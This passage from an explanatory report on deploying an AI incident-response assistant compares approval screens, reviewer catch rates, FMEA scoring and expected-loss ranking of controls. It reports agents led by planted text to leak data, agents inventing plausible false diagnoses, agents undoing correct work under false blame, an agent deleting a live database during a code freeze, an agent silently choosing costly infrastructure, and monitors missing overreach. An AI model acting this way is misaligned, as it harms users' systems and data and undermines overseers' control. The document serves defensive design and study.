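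A reviewer who sees a complete command may still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. One prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

Leaks are hard to spot because every part of the request can look harmless. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who wants an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Planted text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name gives no hint of the contents. An engineer who lets the assistant post "checkout-errors.csv"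 in the incident channel faces the same problem if the file contains unmasked log lines.

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each person used one screen and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
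| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either of the last two screens. The volunteers were unpaid and recruited through social media, so engineers who know their own systems might do better.

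A better screen for the checkout rollback could look like this:

```
Change:    roll back checkout from release 4.8 to 4.7
Target:    checkout-prod-eu (production, EU customers)
Errors:    EU 12%, US 0.1%, staging 0%
Runbook:   none used
If wrong:  redeploy 4.8, about 5 minutes
```

Ordinary software should fill in these lines from the live system, because an assistant that has confused two regions will probably repeat the mistake in its own summary. For the failover, the same screen would show the current role and delay of orders-db-2.

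### How carefully people review

Claude Code users approve almost all permission prompts. Anthropic's post on building auto mode puts the approval rate at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. These figures alone don't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. If 2% of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 98%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, so they do push back on larger decisions.

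An experiment in the 2026 post gives more direct evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid professional testers use the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

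Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share to 89.6%. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts. The testers also had no systems of their own at risk, whereas an engineer whose shop is losing orders has more reason to read carefully but less time.

The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did much better, catching between 45% and 76% of harmful requests. One likely reason is that half of the requests they saw were harmful, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Dangerous commands are also rare in real operations, though an on-call engineer probably sees far fewer prompts in a day than a programmer does.

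The catch rate matters a great deal even when harmful actions are rare. If an assistant proposes N actions a year, a share p of them are harmful, and the reviewer catches a share c of those, then

harmful actions that get through = N · p · (1 − c)

Suppose the assistant proposes 300 actions a year and 2% of them are harmful, both invented figures. Of those 6 harmful actions, a reviewer who catches 80% would let 1.2 through, and one who catches 40% would let 3.6 through. At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, 5.2 would get through.

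Many people also turn approval prompts off. This contributed to 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, and Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. Operators can prevent this by enforcing approval outside the assistant, with a credential that works only after approval. Amazon attributes the Kiro outage to permissions that were broader than expected.

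The most encouraging evidence comes from *ARGUS* (2026), a study of a diagnostic assistant for Kubernetes, which reports that engineers on one on-call team check each suggested command before running it. However, this finding rests on interviews with only six engineers about their own organisation's tool. Running a command by hand may also encourage more thought than clicking a button to approve it.

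### Wrong advice under time pressure

Experts can abandon a correct judgment when software disagrees. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of the AI-assisted judgments, wrong advice led an expert to abandon an estimate that had been correct. The total includes judgments where the AI was right, so the risk when its advice is wrong must be higher.

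Time pressure made the errors resulting from these reversals larger, but it did not make the reversals more frequent. The experts also relied more on the AI when they had less time, though the more experienced ones relied on it less. Earlier research is mixed, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, and some studies found that people rely less on automation when time is short.

An assistant's good record can make its wrong advice more dangerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Engineers may come to trust an incident-response assistant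 in the same way if it diagnoses ten checkout incidents correctly before its first serious mistake.

Rejecting advice also takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort. An engineer who rejects a proposed repair has to find another one while the incident continues.

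None of these experiments tested engineers during an outage. Security staff surveyed in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked overreliance on LLMs as a bigger concern than hallucination. The paper lists a comparison of junior and senior analysts under time pressure as future work.

### True details in a wrong diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis can contain many correct facts. In one attack by Pasquini and colleagues, the assistant looked up the exact name and version of the web server and added them to the planted explanation. The attacker hadn't supplied these details, and outsiders couldn't have seen them. The researchers expect such details to help a false repair pass human review. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on people.

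Assistants can produce the same kind of error without an attacker. In one test in *Causely*, a coding agent had to find the root cause of an incident that didn't exist. It found real connection errors in the checkout logs and blamed them on the restart of another service 74 minutes earlier. An engineer who checked would have found both the errors and the restart, but the restart hadn't caused the errors.

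*CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of cloud incidents, found that models often repeat the visible symptom correctly but invent a plausible cause. In one case, a model correctly identified file upload as the affected component but blamed a generic fault in a service, interface or database. The actual cause was a configuration change in a load balancer.

The engineer therefore has to check the causal link in a diagnosis as well as whether each statement is true, for example by looking for something that should be different if the diagnosis is wrong. If release 4.8 caused checkout's errors, they should have begun when it was deployed, and servers still running 4.7 should be healthy. The approval screen can show when the errors began and whether the 4.7 servers are healthy, even when this contradicts the assistant.

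Anthropic applies a similar idea to its automatic check. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A human reviewer needs some explanation, but could see the target and the live measurements before reading it.

### When the engineer is wrong

Reviewers also reject good repairs. With the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers refused 14.2% of harmless requests. At that rate, the reviewer in the example above would reject about 42 of the 294 harmless actions each year. The real number would probably be lower, because the volunteers saw far more harmful requests than an engineer would.

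An engineer can also talk the assistant out of a correct repair. Suppose the assistant rolls back release 4.8 in checkout-prod-eu, and ten minutes later card payments fail because of an outage at the payment provider. The incident lead writes, "Your rollback broke payments, sort it out." The assistant can't see the provider's systems. If it accepts the incident lead's explanation and redeploys 4.8, it brings back the original fault.

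Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested how agents respond to such accusations. Their benchmark, CAVE-BENCH, has 365 tasks in six domains. In every scored run, the work was correct before a message falsely blamed it for a later problem. The agent could find evidence that supported the work, but it couldn't reach the system containing the facts that would settle the dispute. The accusation didn't name a remedy, so the agent chose any change itself. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

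Afterwards, software replayed a fixed set of events, such as 60 secure connections to a website, and counted the failures. A run was classed as damaging if at least one event failed. Fourteen models were tested, all running in Claude Code, and their rates of damaging runs ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7. The rate was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The study doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

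In one case that closely resembles an incident, an infrastructure lead blamed an approved security certificate setting for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol found that no replacement certificate existed and that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. Three other models given the same evidence kept the setting and requested a check by the certificate provider.

Finding the right evidence often didn't prevent damage. In 11.5% of its runs, Claude Opus 5 cited the evidence for the existing work and then damaged it. These were more than half of its damaging runs. Weaker models more often accepted the blame first. Of the kinds of pressure tested, a message from someone in authority caused the most harm, which is worrying because incidents usually have a person in charge.

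Mao, Qian and colleagues also tried three remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, which caused damage in 41.9% of runs without any remedy. A written rule reduced this to 13.2% by requiring new, checkable evidence before the agent reversed verified work. A gate reduced it to 11.9% by blocking irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed again. A gate that activated only when the agent seemed to be giving in or ignoring evidence reduced it the most, by about 74% to 10.8%.

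The agents in these tests acted without human approval of each change, so the study doesn't show how much approval would help. In the checkout example, approval might not help at all, because the person who demanded the redeployment would also be the one approving it. A second confirmation should come from another engineer.

All the accusations in the benchmark were false, so it can't show whether the remedies make agents defend work that is wrong. Engineers often have good reason to doubt an assistant, and an assistant that demands proof of every objection could prolong an outage. It could instead name a measurement that would show whether the objection is right, such as the provider's error rate before and after the rollback.

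### Google's three-part scheme

Google doesn't treat approval as its main long-term safeguard. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the "Safety Trifecta", a governance scheme for AI in operations. Its first part, transparency, requires an agent to log the signals it used, the explanations it considered, its confidence and its reasons for choosing an action.

The second part is real-time risk evaluation, in which software checks each proposed action against current conditions, such as ongoing deployments, other incidents and the time of day. For example, draining a cell (taking one group of servers out of the load balancer) may be low-risk on a quiet night but high-risk during a regional traffic peak, when the remaining servers have little spare capacity.

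Under the third part, progressive authorisation, a new agent starts with human approval and gains autonomy for specific, well-defined cases once it has shown high precision. Google tests agents nightly on recent incidents and counts a repair as correct only if it exactly matches a verified answer, including the program and version. "Roll back checkout" would fail this test because it doesn't name the version. After an agent gains autonomy, human approval remains a fallback when a safety check fails.

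The tools that carry out changes also enforce their own limits. Before draining a cell, for example, software confirms that enough capacity remains and applies a global rate limit, whether the request comes from an agent or a person. These checks protect against careless approvals as well as bad proposals.

The scheme works only if the risk evaluation considers the right facts. None of the conditions that Papapanagiotou and colleagues name would reveal that orders-db-2 is now a reporting copy.

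### Approving only the risky actions

Asking people about fewer actions could make them more careful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats human attention as a limited resource that each request depletes. Its results come from a model rather than from tests on people, but they fit the decline that Anthropic measured over long sessions. Some products already sort actions by risk. OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites and refuses some high-risk tasks, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

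The sorting can let a harmful action through without review. Anthropic's first published version of its automatic check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. An incident assistant could similarly treat "fix checkout" as permission to restart the orders database.

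Let s be the share of harmful actions that the sorting wrongly exempts from review. For the 6 harmful actions in the earlier example,

harmful actions that get through = 6 × [s + (1 − s)(1 − c)]

If a shorter queue raises the reviewer's catch rate from 40% to 80% and sorting misses 17% of harmful actions (s = 17%), about 2.0 harmful actions get through, compared with 3.6 when the reviewer sees everything. At these catch rates, sorting remains better until it misses half of the harmful actions. But if the reviewer is no more careful with a shorter queue, sorting can only increase the number that get through.

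The sorting software should determine the risk from the resolved target and the state of the live system. An assistant that wrongly assumes it is working in staging will describe a production deletion as low-risk, and the PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had made this kind of guess. A fixed list of safe actions isn't enough either, because a rollback can be dangerous if the new release has changed the database format.

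Approval also delays action during an outage. Even the 33 seconds people needed with the best screen would mean about 8,000 more failed checkout requests, and finding an available engineer can take much longer. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated this trade-off for security alerts. When a human reviewed every alert, the system contained 32 attacks, at a median of 28.7 minutes. Automatic action contained only 17, at a median of 8.9 minutes, and 2 of its 16 daily actions hit harmless activity. Outages differ from attacks, but the simulation shows that faster action can come with both wrong actions and missed cases.

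Approval is worth the wait if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm caused by the delay. If L is the cost of a harmful action and D the cost of waiting, this means

p · c · L > D

Suppose an engineer takes two minutes to respond, during which 28,800 checkout requests fail. If 2% of rollbacks are harmful and the engineer catches 40% of them, approval prevents more failures than it causes only if a harmful rollback would make more than 3.6 million requests fail, about as many as in four hours of the current outage. A rollback that the team can reverse in minutes is unlikely to do that much damage, so the assistant can reasonably act first and then inform the engineer.

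For the failover to orders-db-2, the old runbook has a 67% chance of being wrong under the earlier decay model. With the same reviewer, approval is worthwhile if a bad failover does more harm than about seven and a half minutes of the outage. Splitting new orders between two databases would easily do more harm than that. An automatic check of the database's role would catch the error without the two-minute wait.

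Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though its own testers caught few dangerous commands. That advice makes sense only if the review is more careful than the usual click on a prompt. Amazon's outdated-wiki incident shows that an engineer's involvement doesn't guarantee a careful review. For an irreversible change, the team could require the engineer to type the target's name and confirm its current role from a source other than the assistant. These checks would be tedious for every restart but reasonable for the few actions a year that could destroy data.

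## Ranking the failures and choosing what to fix first

A team can't fix all four failures at once, so it has to choose where to start. Engineers in other industries often make this choice with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) traces the method to a 1949 US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, and hospitals now use it.

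An FMEA separates what goes wrong (the failure mode) from its cause and its effect. In the checkout example, the cause might be a command without a namespace, the mode a rollback in checkout-prod-us, and the effect that American customers lose a working release. The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales, where 10 is always the worst:

- severity (S), how bad the effect is
- occurrence (O), how often the cause arises
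- detection (D), how hard it is to catch the failure before it does harm

Written criteria give the numbers a meaning. On the severity scale in Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a failure scores 1 if the customer probably won't notice it and 7 or 8 if it leaves the product inoperable. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

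The scores below are invented, but a team could plausibly choose them for the checkout assistant.

| Failure | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 7 | 4 | 8 | 224 |
| Overcollection | 3 | 9 | 8 | 216 |
| Stale runbook | 7 | 5 | 6 | 210 |
| Wrong target | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |

Under this ranking, the team would fix leaks first and wrong-target actions last. Deleting the orders database would carry less than half the weight of reading too many log lines.

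The top three scores are also too close to rank reliably. If one engineer thinks stale steps are slightly harder to detect and gives them a 7, the stale runbook moves from third to first with a score of 245. If another gives leakage a 3 for occurrence, it drops from first to third with 168.

### Why multiplying scores misleads

The scores are ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Wheeler (2011) argues in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that multiplying such numbers is meaningless, because multiplication requires a scale with equal steps and a true zero.

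Wheeler also shows that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different products, so very different problems get the same number. Under the car industry's criteria, a dangerous failure in one vehicle in three scores 360 if engineers have a fairly good chance of catching it before production. A cosmetic flaw that is just as common also scores 360 if they can't catch it at the design stage.

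The car industry has long known about this problem. In the 2008 edition of its FMEA manual, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG, 2008) suggested that companies not use the RPN as their main measure of risk. Quality Digest (2020) describes an older rule that any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention whatever its RPN. Under that rule, the wrong-target failure would have needed attention despite ranking last.

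In 2019 AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaces the RPN with a rating called Action Priority, as VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) confirms. The team looks up its three scores in a table that gives severity the most weight and detection the least. Barsalou compares a failure scored 10, 6 and 2 with one scored 2, 6 and 10. Both have an RPN of 120, but the first gets a high priority and the second a low one. The team must act on a high-priority failure or document why its existing controls are enough.

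The new rating doesn't necessarily reduce the work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores and compared the new rating with a rule that requires action at an RPN of 100 or more. The number of actions stayed the same if the team acted on high and medium priorities, and fell only if it ignored the medium ones.

Wheeler's simpler fix is to score each factor from 1 to 5 and write the digits side by side, with severity first. Halving the scores above and rounding up gives 513 for the wrong target, 433 for the stale runbook, 424 for leakage and 254 for overcollection. The wrong target now comes first, which seems right.

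But when severity comes first, frequency only breaks ties. A meteorite strike on the data centre would score at least 511 and outrank a stale runbook that causes trouble every month. Neither Wheeler's code nor Action Priority shows how much money or time a fix is worth, so the team also needs estimates in real units.

### Ranking by expected loss

The expected loss from a failure is the average amount it costs in a year:

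expected loss = failures a year × chance that one goes uncaught × cost of an uncaught failure

Suppose the shop's assistant handles 1,000 incidents a year and needs approval for changes. Every input in this table is invented.

| Failure | Failures a year | Chance uncaught | Uncaught a year | Cost of each | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 3 | 25% | 0.75 | $400,000 | $300,000 |
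| Stale runbook | 30 | 40% | 12 | $15,000 | $180,000 |
| Data leakage | 20 | 80% | 16 | $10,000 | $160,000 |
| Overcollection | 300 | 90% | 270 | $200 | $54,000 |

The wrong target moves from last place to first because ranks compress large differences into a small range. Its severity score is 3.3 times that of overcollection, but its cost is 2,000 times as high. Overcollection happens 100 times as often, but its frequency score is only 4.5 times as high, so ranks understate this difference too, though by much less.

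Unlike ranks, dollar amounts and event counts can be multiplied and checked against records. If the team assumes 30 stale-runbook failures a year and finds 90 in its tickets, it can correct the estimate, but no record can show that an occurrence score of 5 was wrong.

### Which inputs change the order

The estimates are still guesses, so the team should check how far off each one can be without changing the ranking. They can do this by varying one row at a time.

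| Failure | Change that would alter first place | Equivalent cost per uncaught failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Its loss falls by more than 40% | Below $240,000 |
| Stale runbook | Its loss rises by more than 67% | Above $25,000 |
| Data leakage | Its loss rises by more than 88% | Above $18,750 |
| Overcollection | Its loss rises more than 5.5 times | Above $1,111 |

We can be fairly confident that overcollection has the lowest direct cost. The stale runbook's second place is much less certain, because leakage would overtake it if the average leak cost $11,250 instead of $10,000.

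Estimates like these could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Suppose each of the four losses has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of its estimate, and that the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction. There is then about a 71% chance that wrong-target actions cause a larger loss than stale runbooks, and about a 96% chance that they cause a larger loss than overcollection. The chance that stale runbooks cause a larger loss than leaks is only 55%. The team can therefore start with wrong targets, but it shouldn't spend long deciding whether to fix stale runbooks or leaks next.

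The frequency of leaks deserves the closest look. The table uses 20 per 1,000 incidents, but the earlier estimate, based on GPT-5's disclosure rate in simulated office work, was about 8% of investigations, or 80 leaks. At the same catch rate and average cost, 80 leaks would cost the shop $640,000 a year and put leakage first by a wide margin. Many of the extra leaks would probably be minor, such as a server's private address in an internal channel, which would lower the average cost. Leakage would still rank first unless that average fell below about $4,700.

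The shop's own history is little help in judging the risk of wrong targets. At 0.75 uncaught events a year, 47% of years would have none, so a clean year doesn't show that the problem is solved. Even after 1,000 incidents with no uncaught event, the true rate could be as high as 3 a year (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval), with an expected loss of $1.2 million.

An average cost can also obscure a rare but disastrous loss. The $400,000 average could mean that 49 of every 50 uncaught wrong-target actions cost $8,000 and the fiftieth costs $19.6 million because it destroys the orders database and its backups. The expected loss is the same as if every action cost $400,000, but a small shop might survive a $400,000 loss and not a $19.6 million one. It makes sense to deal with any failure that could end the business before calculating averages. Here, that means keeping backups where the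 assistant's credential can't delete them.

### One failure can cause another

The four failures aren't independent, although the table treats them as if they were. Barsalou lists this as a general weakness of FMEA, which doesn't account for failures caused by several events together. He also notes that the same event can be a cause, a mode or an effect, depending on where in the chain one looks.

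The failover to orders-db-2, for example, is both a stale-runbook failure, because the assistant follows an outdated step, and a wrong-target action, because it switches checkout to the wrong database. A team that enters the event in both rows counts its impact twice. It can avoid this by assigning each event to the earliest failure in the chain and noting the later ones separately.

Al Hasan and Biswas found both kinds of chain in public reports about coding agents. In one report, an agent relied on a documentation file eight days out of date and tried to overwrite a working production environment with redundant code. In another, an agent searched a local file for a way around a connection error, and production secrets from the file ended up in an outside service's logs. The second agent could leak those secrets only because it had first read a file that held more than it needed.

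Links like these change the value of a fix. Suppose half of the leaks happen only because the assistant has read data it didn't need (another invented figure). Ending overcollection would then also prevent half of the leakage loss:

$54,000 + 0.5 × $160,000 = $134,000

This is two and a half times the amount in overcollection's own row. Similarly, if a third of uncaught wrong-target actions begin with an outdated runbook, and the team has recorded them under wrong targets, keeping runbooks correct saves $180,000 + $100,000 = $280,000. Ending wrong-target actions altogether saves only slightly more, $300,000.

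Savings from fixing linked failures can't be added together. Ending overcollection saves $134,000 and ending leaks saves $160,000, but ending both saves $214,000 rather than $294,000, because both figures include the same $80,000 of leaks.

A fix for one failure can also make another worse. If the team limits telemetry so tightly that the assistant misdiagnoses more incidents, it will also take more wrong-target actions. One extra uncaught wrong-target action every three years would cost about $133,000 a year and cancel almost all the benefit of ending overcollection. The staged search described earlier, which starts with counts from every service, reduces this risk.

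The expected losses above cover only accidents, but planted text can also lead to any of the four failures. It is better to rank attacks by the worst outcome that the controls still allow than by a guess at the number of attempts.

### Ranking at each level of permission

The figures so far are for an assistant that needs approval to make changes. An assistant with read-only access can't change the wrong target itself, but an engineer can still act on its bad advice, as one did in Amazon's outdated-wiki incident.

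Suppose that with read-only access, engineers follow bad advice about a target 0.15 times a year and bad advice from a stale runbook 8 times a year. With autonomous write access, nobody reviews the actions, so suppose that twice as many failures of each type go uncaught as when actions need approval. All of these figures are invented.

| Failure | Read-only | Write with approval | Autonomous write |
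|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | $60,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Stale runbook | $120,000 | $180,000 | $360,000 |
| Data leakage | $160,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| Overcollection | $54,000 | $54,000 | $54,000 |
| Total | $394,000 | $694,000 | $1,174,000 |

For a read-only assistant, leakage ranks first and the wrong target falls to third, just ahead of overcollection. The leakage and overcollection rows don't change because every assistant in the table reads the same logs and posts to the same channels. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, makes a similar point about an assistant that drafts customer replies. A person who reviews each message can block it, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them another way.

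The totals also show what each increase in autonomy costs. Moving from approval to autonomous write adds $480,000 a year, or $480 per incident, so it is worthwhile only if faster repairs save more than $480 per incident on average. In the checkout outage, a two-minute wait for an engineer means 28,800 failed requests, and autonomy would be worthwhile if each one cost the shop more than 1.7 cents. Most incidents are much milder, so the average saving may well be less than $480.

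The team can choose different levels for different actions. It can avoid most of the added loss by still requiring approval for changes that are hard to reverse.

### What public incident counts leave out

Measured frequencies would be better than invented ones, but the available counts are biased. Of the 547 coding-agent failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed, 134 were destructive operations and 44 leaked secrets. Because of the bias, these counts don't establish that destructive operations are three times as common as leaks.

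But a user can report only a failure that they notice. A deleted database stops working at once, while a password in an old chat message may never attract attention. To estimate the true number of failures, the reports have to be divided by the chance that a failure gets reported:

true number = reports / chance of a report

If users report one in ten deletions and one in fifty leaks (invented rates), the 134 reported deletions and 44 reported leaks imply 1,340 actual deletions and 2,200 actual leaks. Leaks are more common than deletions if users are less than about a third as likely to report a leak as they are to report a deletion. Nobody has measured either reporting rate, but a gap that large seems quite plausible.

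A quiet failure can last for months. In one of the reports, a developer asked a coding agent to set up cloud infrastructure for a small dataset, and the agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without warning the developer. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill, for an environment that should have cost about $30. A bill might also reveal excess log reading, but it wouldn't reveal an ordinary leak.

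Stale runbooks are hard to find in these counts for another reason. Al Hasan and Biswas classify the attempt to overwrite production from an old file as "contextual forgetting". That category has 89 reports, but it mainly covers agents that lose track of the state of their work or of earlier instructions, so the total is not a count of outdated documents.

The number of papers about a failure is no better a guide to how often it happens. Among the 185 papers in the same study, 13 dealt with leaked secrets and none with destructive operations, although destructive operations were the more common of the two in the user reports. This may be partly because researchers can test for leaked secrets without giving an agent a live system to damage.

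Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits from a high count. Like the bug-report counts, the figure gives no failure rate, so a team can't use it to fill in the expected-loss table.

The team can get better figures from its own system by looking for failures instead of waiting for complaints. To measure leaks, it can write a fake password into the checkout logs and later search chat channels, tickets and the assistant's memory for it. To measure overcollection, an engineer can review 100 randomly chosen sessions. If 30 of them contain unnecessary reads, the true share is probably between 22% and 40%, which is precise enough for ranking.

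Random sampling won't work for wrong targets, because at 3 cases in 1,000 incidents a sample of 100 would usually contain none. The team can record the commands that its credentials and checks block, since each blocked command aimed at a wrong target is a near miss. It can also replay past incidents in a test environment and count how often the assistant names the wrong resource.

### OpenAI's measures and OWASP's list

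Published frameworks offer two other ways to set priorities. OpenAI's guide uses three measures of what an agent could do:

- The reachable surface is everything the agent can read, change or send data to.
- The effective blast radius extends the idea of an action's blast radius to the whole agent.
- The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make a decision.

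The last of these is the most useful addition, because it reveals what an approval step fails to cover. The checkout assistant might look like this at each level of permission:

| Level | Maximum completed effect |
|---|---|
| Read-only | It posts customers' data in a channel with 400 readers |
| Write with approval | It does the same, because posting a message needs no approval |
| Autonomous write | It switches checkout to the reporting copy, and new orders go missing |

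The approval step protects production, but the most serious action the assistant can take without review is the same as for a read-only assistant. A team that worries only about repairs could easily miss this.

OpenAI recommends setting priorities by what an agent can affect, which actions it can complete without another decision, and how hard the effects are to reverse. It also advises teams to consider which outcomes would be hard to detect afterwards, which partly corrects for the bias towards visible failures. The first three measures leave out frequency, which is a drawback for ordering work because a weekly mistake gets the same weight as one that happens once in ten years. But a team can apply them before the assistant handles its first incident, by reading its permissions.

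OWASP is a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents ten risks for AI agents, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. Only some of the four failures fit these risks well.

| Failure | Nearest OWASP entries | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Tool misuse (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | Good |
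| Stale runbook | Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) | Poor, because nobody poisoned the runbook |
| Overcollection | Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | Partial, because an agent can read too much with proper access |
| Data leakage | Goal hijack (ASI01), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | Good for attacks and credentials, weaker for careless reports |

The list covers more than attacks. TechRepublic's summary, *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, includes ambiguous prompts and excessive privileges under tool misuse, and credentials that an agent leaks unintentionally under privilege abuse. But a document that is outdated and not malicious has no obvious place in the list. None of the eight classes of failure to test in OpenAI's guide covers outdated documents either. A team that relied on either framework alone might never examine its runbooks.

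OWASP's entries also overlap, which makes incidents difficult to count. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list Replit's coding agent, which deleted a live database during a code freeze, as an example of a rogue agent (ASI10). A team looking for past database deletions would have to check that entry as well as those for tool misuse and privilege abuse.

According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 experts and practitioners contributed to its list, which makes it a good checklist for failures a team hasn't thought of, such as a compromised tool from an outside supplier (ASI04). The list doesn't replace an estimate of losses, because expert agreement doesn't show how often a failure happens in a particular organization or what it costs there.

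A separate OWASP scoring system, AIVSS-Agentic, comes closer to a ranking. It starts from the technical severity of a security flaw and increases it according to ten properties of the agent, such as its autonomy and the range of its tools. Each property scores 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if unrestricted. The increase makes sense because the same flaw does more harm in an assistant that can act alone.

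However, the three levels are again only ranks. An assistant that needs approval for one action in ten and one that needs it for nine in ten could both score 0.5 for autonomy, though their risks are very different. The scoring system is also designed for vulnerabilities, so it suits the flaw in Azure SRE Agent's event stream better than an outdated runbook.

OWASP's list is most useful to the checkout team at the start, for finding failures the team has missed. OpenAI's measures are most useful for identifying the worst outcome of each failure. Expected loss is still the better basis for deciding what to fix first, because the team can compare it with the cost of a fix.

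### Loss avoided per day of work

The largest failure isn't always the best place to start. A cheap fix for a smaller failure may save more for the same effort:

value of a control = (loss it avoids − new losses it causes) / days of work

The next table applies this to five controls for the assistant that needs approval. It assumes, as before, that half of the leaks depend on overcollection. The effects and days of work are invented, and each saving covers the first year and assumes no other control is in place.

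| Control | Assumed effect | Loss avoided | Days | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the write credential to one environment and a few operations | 60% of wrong-target loss | $180,000 | 10 | $18,000 |
| Make log queries narrow by default | Half of overcollection, and the leaks that depend on it | $67,000 | 5 | $13,400 |
| Redact known secrets before the model reads logs | Half of leakage loss | $80,000 | 10 | $8,000 |
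| Add live checks to risky runbook steps | 60% of stale-runbook loss | $108,000 | 15 | $7,200 |
| Retest every runbook about every six weeks | 80% of stale-runbook loss | $144,000 | 360 | $400 |

The credential limit comes first. It will also block a few correct repairs, but if that prolongs 20 incidents a year at $1,000 each, the limit still saves $16,000 per day of work, enough to keep it first. Narrow queries come second because they take little work and also prevent leaks, even though overcollection causes the smallest loss of the four failures.

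Retesting every runbook has the second-largest saving in the table but by far the worst return. The 360 days of work a year come from about 60 checks a month at half a day each. If a day of an engineer's time costs $800, the team would spend $288,000 to avoid $144,000 in losses. Live checks on the risky steps avoid three quarters as much loss for a small fraction of the work.

The team should recalculate after each step, because one control reduces what is left for the next. Once queries are narrow by default, a quarter of the leaks disappear and the remaining leakage loss is $120,000. Redaction then saves $60,000 instead of $80,000, or $6,000 per day, and drops behind the runbook checks. The best order is therefore:

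1. Limit the credential.
2. Narrow the default queries.
3. Add live checks to risky runbook steps.
4. Redact known secrets.

Together, these fixes take 40 days and reduce the expected annual loss from $694,000 to $279,000. The order of the last two could easily change, since redaction would move back ahead if it took eight days instead of ten. A team that already knows its logs contain passwords should probably redact them first anyway, because each password could give access to another system.

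A read-only assistant has no write access for the credential limit to restrict, so that fix drops off the list. Narrow queries come first, followed by redaction at $6,000 per day. The runbook checks fall to $4,800 per day because engineers already catch more of the outdated steps. For an autonomous assistant, the credential limit and the runbook checks are each worth twice as much as they are with approval. This moves the runbook checks ahead of narrow queries, at $14,400 per day.

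If outsiders can write into the logs, an assistant with write access also needs to be limited to a fixed list of actions. The value of this limit per day of work is hard to calculate because nobody can estimate the number of attacks.

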